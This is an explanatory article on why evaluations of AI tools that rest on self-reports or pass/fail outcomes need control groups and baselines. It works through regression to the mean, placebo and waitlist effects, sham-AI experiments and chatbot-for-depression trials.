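# Control Groups and Baselines in AI Evaluations with Self-Reported or Pass/Fail Outcomes

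## How a test can be passed without any effect of the AI

A control group is a group of people in an experiment who don't receive the treatment or tool being tested, so that researchers can compare their results with those of the people who do. A baseline is a reference result used for a similar comparison, such as the score of a human expert or a trivial program on the same tasks. Both matter in evaluations of artificial intelligence because many of those evaluations rely on self-reported or pass/fail outcomes, which can occur without any contribution from the AI. Users may report that they feel less depressed since they began talking to a chatbot, or that they work faster with a coding assistant. In a pass/fail evaluation, someone sets a pass mark in advance and counts how many people or programs reach it. The share of passes that occurs with no treatment, or with no relevant ability, is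 the floor rate, and nobody knows how high it is without a comparison.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI builds for emotional support. After four weeks, the users' average rating of their own sleep had risen from 4.38 to 5.02 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their average life satisfaction from 4.96 to 5.46. They were also happier with their relationships and left home on slightly more days. The gains were small, with a Cohen's d (a difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores) between 0.14 and 0.26, but chance is unlikely to explain them in a sample this large. Because everyone in the study used Ash, it can't show what the same people would have reported after four weeks without it. The paper, two of whose authors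 are Slingshot employees, acknowledges that natural recovery or a statistical drift back towards the average could explain the change.

For any one user, the causal effect of the chatbot is the difference between that person's score at week four with the chatbot and the same person's score at week four without it. Only one of those scores ever exists. Researchers therefore settle for the average effect across a group, which they can estimate if chance alone decides who gets the chatbot. The people who miss out then stand in for what would have happened to the people who got it. A group formed in this way is a control arm. In a one-group study the starting score has to do that job instead, and the arithmetic shows what goes wrong:

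observed change = (score with the AI − score without the AI) + (score without the AI − starting score)

The causal effect of the AI is the difference between the final score with the AI and the final score without it. The difference between the final score without the AI and the starting score is the change that would have happened anyway. A one-group study measures only the sum of these two differences.

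People who opened Ash on more days rated themselves somewhat higher at week four, after adjusting for their starting scores, but this does not show that Ash helped them. Active days explained only about 1% of the remaining variation, and people whose mood is already improving may be more inclined to open an app.

### The parts of an observed change

Change that would have happened without the AI has several sources. One is the natural course of the problem, as low moods lift, bad periods at work end, and people get support from friends. Another is regression to the mean, the statistical tendency of people chosen for an extreme score to score closer to the average next time. Doctors often call both spontaneous improvement.

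Answering a questionnaire once can also change how people answer it the next time. They get used to the items or understand them differently, and on a skills test they improve with practice. Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not just spontaneous remission* that some people may overstate their symptoms on the form that decides whether they get help, and then have no reason to overstate them later.

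People's reports or behaviour can change because they believe they are being helped. This is called an expectation effect, and it may include a real change in how they feel. People may also feel the same but give more favourable answers to please the researcher, the clinician or the app. Researchers cannot distinguish an expectation effect from this wish to please by using a questionnaire.

Dropout can also raise the pass rate without any effect of the AI. Suppose that 73 of 100 users improve, and that all 73 fill in the final form but only half of the other 27 do. The share of improvers among respondents is then 84%, although the same 73 people improved. Van Swearingen and colleagues counted only people who completed the week-four questionnaire. Those people had used Ash on a median of 19 days, compared with 11 in a random sample of users who were still opening the app in week four. The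 direction of the resulting bias is uncertain, as the authors note, because people may leave when they feel terrible or when they feel fine.

Whatever remains is the AI's own effect. Adding up the parts is a simplification, because they can interact (a hopeful person may use the chatbot more), but it is good enough for deciding what a comparison group has to do.

### Regression to the mean, worked through

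Suppose a symptom questionnaire, on which higher scores are worse, has a population mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and people's scores a month apart correlate at 0.6. On average, 60% of a person's distance from the mean then carries over to the next occasion. The rest comes from temporary causes, such as a bad week or a careless answer. Someone who scores 16 is 6 points above the mean, so their expected next score is 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 13.6, an improvement of 2.4 points without any treatment.

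Individual results scatter around 13.6 with a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 4. If they are normally distributed, we can calculate the floor rate for any pass mark. About 73% of such people will score below 16 next time and so count as improved. About 26% will improve by 5 points or more, and 8% will halve their score.

If the same people use a chatbot that only raises their hopes, and hope lowers the reported score by 1 point, the figures become 80%, 34% and 13%. If the chatbot also lowers the score by another point through its own effect, they become 86%, 44% and 18%.

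| People who start at 16 | Improve at all | Improve by 5 points or more | Halve their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 73% | 26% | 8% |
| Expectation effect of 1 point | 80% | 34% | 13% |
| Expectation effect of 1 point and AI effect of 1 point | 86% | 44% | 18% |
| No treatment, noisier questionnaire (correlation 0.4) | 78% | 38% | 17% |

A stricter pass mark lowers the pass rate among untreated people from 73% to 8%, but passing a strict mark still doesn't prove that the AI helped. In the last row, where the questionnaire is less reliable and scores correlate at 0.4 instead of 0.6, 17% of untreated people halve their score. A one-group study in which 17% or 18% of people halve their symptoms therefore can't show whether the chatbot was useful or the questionnaire was noisy. A stricter mark also doesn't reliably widen the gap between the treated and untreated groups. The one-point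 improvement due to the AI adds about 10 percentage points to the pass rate at the middle mark and only about 6 at the loosest, with a similar gain at the strictest.

The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In the Ash study, the starting ratings of sleep, satisfaction and days out explained between 27% and 37% of the variance in the same ratings at week four, which corresponds to correlations of 0.52 to 0.61. Life satisfaction had a correlation of about 0.53 and rose by half a point from 4.96. If Ash's users came from a population that averages 6.0 (the study cites a cross-national figure of 6.7) and signed up because they were at a low point, a rough calculation shows that regression to the mean would produce the entire half-point rise. It is not known whether this was the case. People who seek out a support app may well be less satisfied in the long run too, in which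 case regression to the mean would produce a smaller rise.

Selecting participants by score makes the problem worse. An earlier study of the same chatbot, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), did this by enrolling 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, again without a control arm. After ten weeks, depression scores had fallen by a d of 0.93, which is conventionally a large drop. Yet the study's analysis of individual trajectories put 57.2% of participants in a non-responding group, so a large average change can occur even when most people respond little. Neither figure measures the chatbot's effect, because the study had no untreated group to show how much participants would have changed without it.

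Huhn and colleagues measured part of the improvement that must be subtracted from a before-and-after result to find a treatment's effect. They studied 8,744 patients of a Stockholm clinic that provides treatment online. All the patients rated their symptoms when they referred themselves and again at the start of treatment, a median of 51 days later. Although they had not yet received any therapy, their depression scores fell from 25.5 to 23.1 on a 54-point scale (d = 0.38), and their insomnia scores also fell (d = 0.58). Social anxiety scores hardly changed, and rose slightly on one of the two questionnaires.

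Patients who waited longer improved only slightly more, which suggests that gradual recovery was not the main cause. Waiting time accounts for an estimated 19% of the drop among depressed patients and 8% among those with insomnia. Most of the drop occurred regardless of how long people waited, which points to measurement error, reactions to the questionnaire, relief after seeing a clinician, or exaggeration on the first form. The records cannot separate these causes. The clinic applied no formal cut-off score, so regression caused by a threshold probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

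A one-group study that takes its starting score from the screening form counts the whole early drop as a benefit of the treatment. Ash's users gave their starting ratings after their first session with the chatbot, up to a week after joining, so some of the early drop, and any immediate benefit from Ash, may already have occurred by then.

### What each kind of control arm removes

In a no-treatment control, researchers measure participants but don't treat them. In the waitlist version, they also tell participants that the treatment will come later. Participants in an active control do something that takes similar time and attention but lacks the ingredient being tested, such as reading self-help pages for as long as others talk to the chatbot. Researchers describe a sham AI to participants as AI, but it gives no real help. Experimenters have already tried this with word puzzles.

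| Part of the change | No treatment | Waitlist | Active control | Sham AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural course | Removed | Removed, unless waiting slows recovery | Removed | Removed |
| Regression to the mean | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Practice and reactions to the form | Removed if the schedule matches | Removed if the schedule matches | Removed if the schedule matches | Removed if the schedule matches |
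| Time and attention | Remains | Remains | Removed | Removed if the sham takes as long |
| Expectation | Remains | Remains | Partly removed | Removed if people believe in the sham |
| Wish to please | Remains | Remains | Partly removed | Removed if people believe in the sham |
| Uneven dropout | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Some trials have failed to meet the condition about matching schedules. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) describes a smoking trial whose staff monitored smoking for a week before treatment in the placebo group but not in the untreated group. The two groups then changed by very different amounts, and the reviewers left the trial out of their main analysis.

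People in an untreated arm know they are getting no treatment, and this can bias their answers. *Improving Rehabilitation Research to Optimize Care and Outcomes*, which draws on a series of World Health Organization reviews about low back pain, warns that these participants may report worse outcomes simply because they did not expect to improve. The treatment then looks effective by comparison. In three of those reviews, 13 of 69 trials compared the treatment with no intervention.

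A sham treatment may itself have an effect. Sham acupuncture is the standard example. *The Placebo Effect in Medicine and Clinical Practice* (2025) describes how a needle in the "wrong" place, or one that never pierces the skin, can still set off physical responses that relieve pain. Talking treatments are even harder to fake. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* argues that no true placebo exists for psychotherapy, and a sham therapy chatbot would have the same problem. Participants would recognize a chatbot that replied with nonsense as a sham, but one that listened politely and replied kindly might supply some of the help it is meant to lack, and the trial would then understate the real chatbot's effect.

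Dropout needs a different remedy, because random assignment balances the arms only at the start. Disappointed users can leave the chatbot arm while people on a waitlist stay for their turn. The usual remedy is to analyse everyone in the arm they were assigned to and to treat missing answers cautiously, for instance by counting anyone who drops out as not improved.

The right comparison also depends on what "without the AI" means. A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot or nothing may be content to count patients' hope of getting better as part of the benefit. Someone who claims that the model's advice makes people better needs a control group with just as much hope.

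### Trials with an untreated arm

Medical trials that randomise people to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment can separate spontaneous improvement from the effects of placebo and treatment. Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled 37 such trials, covering 2,900 patients and eight conditions. Most of the treatments were psychological or physical, such as hypnosis, cognitive behaviour therapy and acupuncture, and only five trials tested drugs, so these trials are closer to a chatbot trial than one might expect. Untreated patients improved on their starting scores by 0.24 standard deviations, patients on placebo by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. Spontaneous improvement therefore accounted for 24% of the change in the treated arms, and placebo for another 20%. The treatment itself accounted for the remaining change, a little over half, though the researchers suspect that some of this is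 also bias.

The averages combine conditions with very different results. The spontaneous share was 45% for nausea, 40% for smoking and 34% for phobia, while untreated patients with insomnia or obesity did not improve at all. The insomnia result is surprising because insomnia scores at the Stockholm clinic dropped more than any others before treatment. The timing of the first measurement may explain the difference, since a trial that takes its starting scores after screening misses the early drop. The difference may also be noise, as the pooled insomnia trials had only 83 untreated patients.

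Krogsbøll and colleagues also object to calling all the improvement in a placebo arm the "placebo effect", because it includes whatever would have happened without the placebo. They searched the website of the medical journal *BMJ* for the phrase and found this mistake in 90% of the articles. People who evaluate AI could make the same mistake about improvement in a sham arm.

*Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, a systematic review by Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche for the medical evidence network Cochrane, examines how much of an effect comes from belief, using 202 trials that compared placebo with no treatment. On continuous scales, placebo improved outcomes that patients reported themselves by 0.26 standard deviations and outcomes that an observer reported by 0.13. One would expect a gap in this direction if belief mostly affects what people say, but the gap was modest, and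 it disappeared in the trials with yes-or-no outcomes, where the relative risk was 0.93 for both kinds of reporting (values below 1 favour placebo). Only 16 of the 202 trials had a low risk of bias. The reviewers found no important clinical effects in general and thought it difficult to tell a real effect on patients' reports from biased reporting.

Newer syntheses have found effects of roughly the same size. *Placebo analgesia in physical and psychological interventions* pooled 17 three-arm pain trials from a search that ran to July 2023 and found a short-term advantage of 0.21 for a sham treatment over no treatment. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) covered 60 trials of placebos that participants knew to be placebos. These improved self-reports by 0.39 standard deviations. On objective measures, which covered physiology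 and behaviour, the estimate was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.29. The difference between the two kinds of outcome was statistically significant.

The open-label result is a problem for anyone who relies on user ratings. Participants in those trials knew that their pill or nasal spray was a placebo, and most had heard an encouraging explanation of why placebos work. That was enough to shift their answers by more than any change that Ash's users reported. The two quantities are not strictly comparable, because Fendel and colleagues measured a difference between arms, while the Ash figures are changes within one group. But a product that its makers present as clinically informed AI surely raises at least as much hope as a sugar pill that people know is a placebo.

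### Untreated depression and the waitlist dispute

Depression is the condition that therapy chatbots most often target, and evidence on it from three-arm trials is limited. Krogsbøll and colleagues attribute 35% of the improvement in treated depression to spontaneous change. Other papers repeat this figure, but it is based on three trials and 42 untreated patients, and the confidence interval for those patients' change ranges from a large improvement to a moderate deterioration. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (2023) cites a similar estimate from a meta-analysis of supportive therapy, in which spontaneous remission accounted for nearly a third of the observed change.

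*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants. It used a demanding pass mark, a halving of symptoms, and counted anyone with missing data as a failure. In the therapy arms 39% passed, compared with 16% of people on waitlists and 19% of people in usual care, who received whatever help they would ordinarily get. A one-group trial of an average therapy would report the 39%, even though the pass rate in control arms is more than two-fifths as high. These figures measure response over the length of a trial and do not show how many people recover fully, or what happens to depressed people who never volunteer for research.

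The gap between 16% and 19% is small, but the two kinds of control arm differ more on continuous scores. Symptoms fell by 0.37 standard deviations on waitlists and by 0.64 in usual care. Therapy arms improved about equally in both sets of trials, so therapy beat waitlists by 0.95 and usual care by 0.63. This difference remained after adjusting for the kinds of patients and therapies involved. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that waitlists artificially hold people back and that trials of therapy for depression should stop using them. They suggest that people who have been promised help wait for it before trying to change anything themselves. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* (2024), a consensus statement, raises the same possibility for pain.

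Another possible explanation is that some usual-care patients may have improved more because they saw a doctor or received another treatment, while waitlist patients simply followed the natural course of their condition. If so, the higher figure from waitlist comparisons is a fair estimate of therapy's benefit over no treatment, not over usual care. The statistics are consistent with this explanation, since the difference in improvement between waitlist and usual-care arms was no longer significant after adjustment for publication bias (p = 0.25), although the difference in therapy's apparent advantage remained significant.

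Comparing people who wait with people who know they will get nothing would settle the matter. The existing evidence weakly favours the view of Cuijpers and colleagues. An older review by Mohr and colleagues, summarised in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, found larger effects of therapy against waitlists than against no-treatment arms. Fendel and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for open-label placebos (0.41 against waitlists and 0.29 against no treatment), but with only nine waitlist trials, it could easily be chance. Both comparisons are between different trials with different patients. A cleaner design keeps the treatment constant and varies only the label. *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* (Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge, 2013) did this with 185 problem drinkers. Everyone received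 the same written feedback, but half were told that it was the intervention and half that they were on a waiting list for the intervention.

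## Word puzzles solved with an AI that did not exist

With software, researchers can easily change only what people believe about a treatment, because participants cannot see whether an algorithm is running. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words while an AI supposedly adjusted the difficulty to suit them. There was no AI and no adjustment, so any difference between people who believed they had AI help and people who knew they had none must come from the belief or from chance.

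For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 369 English speakers online and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group was told that nothing would adapt the puzzles. The second group was told that the software would choose easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. The third group was told that a neural network would read their pulse and emotions from the webcam and set the difficulty according to their stress. Their webcams switched on, but the program recorded nothing. Everyone read all three descriptions before learning which group they were in, then solved the same 20 puzzles, with 45 seconds for each. The researchers dropped people who misunderstood the instructions or barely tried, which left 255.

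Participants said beforehand whether they expected to do better than the other groups, and afterwards whether they thought they had. People given the mistake-based story rated themselves higher than the control arm did both times, though by a somewhat smaller margin afterwards. The webcam story did not significantly change either rating, which is surprising because it was much more elaborate. The control arm solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the mistake-based group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

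In the second experiment, each participant attempted 40 five-letter puzzles with the webcam "AI" and 40 without it, with half starting in each condition. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. This time participants expected the AI to help, predicting that they would solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. After each round, they still rated their performance with the AI as better. They actually solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, or about 24.5 and 24.3 puzzles. On average, their predictions were almost exact for the AI condition and about three puzzles too low for the other.

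### The correlation in the abstract

The groups did not differ in performance in either experiment. The abstract reports that expectations correlated with the number of puzzles solved, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that believing in the AI made people better at the task. The correlation was 0.25 in the first experiment, and something similar would be expected even if participants had never been told about an AI, because people who are good at word puzzles tend to know it.

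Kosch and colleagues give more weight to the pattern across groups. The correlation was 0.40 in the webcam group and only 0.12 in the control arm, though by a rough test the difference falls just short of statistical significance. In the second experiment, people who expected a bigger advantage from the AI also got a bigger one (r = 0.28). Practice could also produce this result, because someone who does the AI round second has already solved 40 puzzles and may therefore both expect more and score higher.

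Random assignment offers a better test, because the story raised expectations regardless of anyone's skill. In the second experiment, it raised expectations by 3.3 puzzles and scores by about 0.2. If expecting one more puzzle helped people solve even half a puzzle more, scores should have risen by around 1.7 puzzles, or about 4 percentage points. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out a gain of that size, since the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 5 points worse with the sham AI to 6 points better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that belief changed what people said about their performance, but weaker evidence that it did not affect the performance itself.

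### A sham AI with a bad reputation

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to raise some participants' expectations of an AI and lower others'. In a laboratory, they attached electrodes to 66 people's fingers and told them that an AI would use their sweat response to adapt a task to them. Roughly half read that the system was cutting-edge and reliable, and had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The others read that it was risky and unreliable, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

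Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, then pressed a key to choose which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. Each person did 200 trials with the AI supposedly active and 200 with it supposedly inactive, and the screen showed which condition applied. The pace varied at random throughout.

Telling participants that the AI would hurt their performance made little difference. Averaged over before and after the task, participants estimated their scores at 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, and the estimates did not clearly differ between the two descriptions of the AI. Participants also did slightly better when they thought the AI was on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%, again with no clear difference between the descriptions. The paper therefore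 claims that people perform better with a fake AI even when warned that it will hurt their performance.

Differences this small could come from practice. People became 23 milliseconds faster from the first half of the experiment to the second, about three times the apparent effect of the AI. Kloft and colleagues were therefore right to vary which condition came first and to include the order in their statistical model.

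Even so, the effect on performance is doubtful. For reaction time, the standardised difference was 0.12 in the 58 people whose data the researchers used. An ordinary paired comparison would give a t of about 0.9, which is far from significant. The published analysis gives a firmer result because it uses more than 22,000 individual responses. As described, it accounts for some people being faster overall but not for the label affecting some people more than others, which makes the average effect look more certain than it is.

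Kloft and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, which assumes that people accumulate noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then choose. According to this model, people gathered evidence faster when the AI was "on" and waited for slightly more of it before answering, which would explain how they could be both quicker and more accurate. But the model was fitted to the same responses, so it doesn't independently confirm that the difference is real.

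Oddly, belief in the AI also hardly mattered. Of the 64 participants whom the researchers kept, 27 said at the end that they had fully believed in the system, 27 had been partly suspicious and 10 had not believed in it. The effect on reaction time did not depend on their answer. Kloft and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness. I would expect an effect of belief to be weaker among people who don't believe, so chance would explain the result at least as well, as would people concentrating harder when they read that something is monitoring them.

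### Can neutral wording cancel expectations?

Researchers often describe their system in neutral terms, hoping to control for participants' expectations. Kloft and colleagues did not test a neutral description. But if people stay optimistic about a system they have just read is unreliable and harmful, a neutral description probably won't eliminate their expectations. Participants seem to arrive with a view of AI in general, and one paragraph about a particular system does not replace it.

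In an online follow-up, all 90 participants included in the analysis read the negative description, but only about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those who didn't have to pass expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI on. Those who did expected about 3 more, a difference not distinguishable from zero, although they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Some of the optimism therefore came from people who had not taken in the warning. The follow-up measured only expectations, so it can't show whether careful readers would have performed any differently.

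Neutral wording alone guarantees very little, so a researcher who relies on it should check that participants have understood it and ask people in every arm, before they start, what they expect.

### A computer mouse with imaginary AI

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, repeated the idea with an ordinary office mouse. Each of 28 students used it three times: once as a plain mouse, once with "predictive AI" that supposedly smoothed the cursor's path, and once with AI that supposedly read biosignals from a sensor under the other hand. The experimenters even staged a small connection error to make the set-up more believable, and no participant said they suspected a deception.

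The students clicked back and forth between targets of varying width and distance. Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, gives the difficulty of each movement as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Dividing difficulty by movement time gives a speed score in bits per second, which the researchers adjusted for how accurately the students clicked.

| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosignal AI" |
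|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |
| Speed (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Errors | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Only the expectations clearly changed. Tests suited to the skewed data did not confirm the lower usability score for the biosignal version, and the inconvenience of resting a hand on a sensor could also explain it. With 28 people, the study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but not a difference as small as the one in the letter task.

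In interviews, however, the same students described the predictive mouse as smoother and faster. This fits the earlier experiments, where people said they had done better with the AI but their scores on the same workload questionnaire did not change significantly. Expectations seem to affect people's answers more when they are asked to compare themselves with and without the AI than when they are asked how tiring the task was. This is a problem for evaluations of AI tools, which often ask users directly whether the tool helped.

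### Beliefs about chatbots that work

The word-puzzle method is hard to use with language models. An assistant that supposedly adjusts difficulty behind the scenes can be absent without anyone noticing, but a sham chatbot has to reply, and a convincing reply may itself help. Researchers have mostly given people a working model instead and varied how they describe it. Such experiments can measure how much a description adds to people's ratings, but not how people would have done without a model.

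Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, assigned 162 people to one of six GPT and Claude models and showed them a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described the assigned model for a third of the participants, a stronger model for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. All participants then worked with their assigned model on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

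Before typing anything, people who had seen the flattering page rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering page. The gap narrowed after the tasks but, according to the researchers, did not close. The main text includes no significance test for the remaining gap. Some narrowing was to be expected because, by design, people who saw flattering descriptions had weaker models on average. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no significant effect on quality.

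The description did affect how people worked. On the acronym task, people who thought they had a stronger model submitted text closer to the model's wording. They also sent more messages, and shorter ones.

Morabito and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model itself. They found that the quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. But they used GPT-5 to grade that work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. A noisy measure of quality will predict most things poorly. People's answers about whether the model had met their expectations did predict the change in opinion, which is unsurprising because both are opinions about the same model from the same session.

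In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between a chatbot with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 participants who also saw an energy label, the 68 who picked the greener three-star version were less satisfied than the others and thought its answers were worse, although they wrote about as many prompts. This may be a placebo effect, as Klesel and Messer call it, but participants chose their own chatbot, and people who give up performance to save energy may be more critical of AI to begin with. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues is better evidence because they assigned the descriptions at random.

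### Should expectation be subtracted at all?

People who use AI outside a laboratory also have expectations about it, so one could object that a trial that removes those expectations measures something that never happens in practice. *Evaluating Interactive AI* (Villa, Welsch and Denisova, 2024) treats placebo effects as a confounding factor that researchers should control. *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* (Blease, 2025) treats them as a real part of mental health care that can relieve pain, depression and anxiety. Blease points to experiments in which patients benefited more from a treatment that a clinician gave openly than from the same treatment given covertly, but she acknowledges that direct evidence for digital tools is lacking.

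Both positions make sense once the total effect is split up:

real AI − no AI = (real AI − sham AI) + (sham AI − no AI)

In this design, people given the real AI and people given the sham believe equally strongly that an AI is helping them. The difference between their results shows what the model contributes, and the difference between the sham and no AI shows the effect of the belief. A claim about the quality of the model's advice concerns only the first difference, but a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot can count both.

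The objection is therefore right about deployment, but it doesn't justify every favourable rating, because some outcomes aren't worth having for their own sake. A depressed patient who feels better because of hope has benefited. But an employer who buys an assistant to get more puzzles solved gains nothing if staff merely think they solved more, and that belief was the only benefit found in the word-puzzle experiments.

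The expectations in a trial also have to resemble those in ordinary use. In the second word-puzzle experiment, people's ratings of their own performance fell by more than a point on the seven-point scale after a single round, with or without the supposed AI, so the results of a short trial may reflect enthusiasm that doesn't last. The AI label also doesn't always help. Blease describes a study in which AI-written messages made people feel more understood than human-written ones, until they learned that an AI had written them.

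Finally, a chatbot's maker can't cite patients' hope as a reason to choose its model over a cheaper one, because any program with an equally convincing description would inspire the same hope.

Running a sham is sometimes impossible, and it can be unethical when participants need real treatment. In such cases, Kosch and colleagues suggest measuring expectations beforehand and adjusting for them statistically. This is better than ignoring expectations, but their own correlations show that people's expectations partly reflect how good they are at the task, so the adjustment also removes some real differences in skill.

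## Therapy chatbots for depression

A convincing sham chatbot may itself help, so researchers can instead compare a chatbot designed for therapy with an ordinary chatbot, and compare both with no chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial that did this with 147 English-speaking adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment.

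The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. Forty-four people used ChatMind, an app whose chatbot follows solution-focused therapy. The chatbot asks about the user's problem and expectations, then helps the user find a small step that would improve the situation. Another 60 people used ordinary ChatGPT and were told to treat it as an AI therapist and talk about whatever was bothering them. Both groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks. The remaining 43 people only filled in questionnaires at the start and end.

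The main depression measure was the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey about the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Scores improved by 2.67 points more with the therapy chatbot, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than in the assessment-only group. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers favour the first-named group, except for well-being, where positive numbers do.

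| Outcome | Therapy chatbot vs assessment only | ChatGPT vs assessment only | Therapy chatbot vs ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |
| Depression severity and impairment (ODSIS) | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) | −0.13 (−0.51 to 0.25) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
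| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

### What each comparison can support

Comparing the therapy chatbot with assessment alone estimates the effect of giving people the app and telling them to use it. That includes the effects of hope, attention and the habit of thinking about one's problems three times a week. This estimate is useful to someone choosing between the app and nothing, but it doesn't show that solution-focused therapy was responsible for the effect.

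ChatGPT, a general chatbot without the therapeutic design, had a 2.47-point advantage over assessment only, which is a reason to doubt that the design was responsible for the therapy chatbot's 2.67-point advantage. If the study had compared only the therapy chatbot with the control arm, the researchers could easily have credited the design with the whole 2.67 points.

The direct comparison between the chatbots estimates what the specialised app adds. The app did 0.19 points better than ChatGPT, with a confidence interval from 2.59 points better to 2.20 points worse. Kuta and colleagues planned their sample around a very large effect (d = 1.24), and a trial would need more than 17,000 people per arm to reliably detect a d of 0.03. The trial gives no reason to prefer the therapy app, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good, because it could have missed a moderate advantage.

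The two chatbot groups also differed in ways besides conversation style. ChatMind's users needed a promotional code to start, and only 39% of them completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The app recorded whether ChatMind's users had started their sessions, whereas ChatGPT's users confirmed each week that they had done theirs. Among people who had followed the instructions, the ChatGPT group did slightly better on both depression scales, though again not significantly.

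The study had no group that spent the same amount of time reflecting on their problems without AI. ChatMind's parent company also makes an app with guided journaling and a mood tracker, which would have been a natural active control. Without such a control, the improvement in both chatbot groups could have come from spending an hour and a half or more in reflection, which participants might also have done by writing in a notebook.

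### An untreated group that did not improve

The assessment-only group's PHQ-9 scores rose by 0.64 points, a slight worsening that chance could easily explain. That rise accounts for part of each chatbot's advantage over this group. The rest comes from drops of about 2.0 points in the therapy chatbot group and about 1.8 points in the ChatGPT group.

In the depression trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled, by contrast, the symptoms of people on waitlists fell by 0.37 standard deviations, which would be about 2.1 points in this sample. If the assessment-only group had improved that much, neither chatbot would have shown any benefit.

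The way people were recruited could explain the flat scores. The trial set no minimum depression score and took people who weren't looking for treatment, so there was little reason to expect regression to the mean. Random assignment makes the comparison fair whether the untreated group's scores rise, fall or stay the same, provided that being in that group doesn't itself affect people's answers.

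The assessment-only group was in effect a waitlist, because the only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind, which all participants received after the three weeks. The researchers also told the group not to use any other chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. Since its members had volunteered for a chatbot study, some may have been disappointed at having to wait, or may have put off doing anything about their mood.

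*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* describes a similar pattern in people with ringing in the ears. Over two months, the average PHQ-9 score rose from 9.29 to 9.64 on the waitlist, while it fell from 10.03 to 8.06 among users of the chatbot Woebot and from 11.97 to 8.88 among users of another chatbot, Tinnibot. Tinnibot's users started 2.7 points above the waitlist, so regression to the mean may account for part of their larger fall. As in the ChatMind trial, the untreated people were on a waitlist, and we can't tell from their flat scores whether waiting kept them from improving.

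### How firm the result is

The therapy chatbot's advantage on the PHQ-9 was only just significant (p = 0.046 after correction for eight planned tests). Kuta and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had registered the choice in advance, but a two-tailed test with the same correction would give a p of about 0.09. ChatGPT's advantage was significant in a two-tailed test (p = 0.02), but that comparison was exploratory and uncorrected.

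On the other depression scale, the ODSIS, neither chatbot had a significant effect. Kuta and colleagues suggest that AI may relieve symptoms more than it improves daily life. But the confidence intervals for the two scales overlap so much that the results may not differ at all.

The average gains from both chatbots were also small, below the 3.3 points that the paper cites as the smallest clinically important difference on the PHQ-9. The confidence interval for the therapy chatbot runs from 0.6 to 4.7 points, so its true effect could be trivial or worthwhile.

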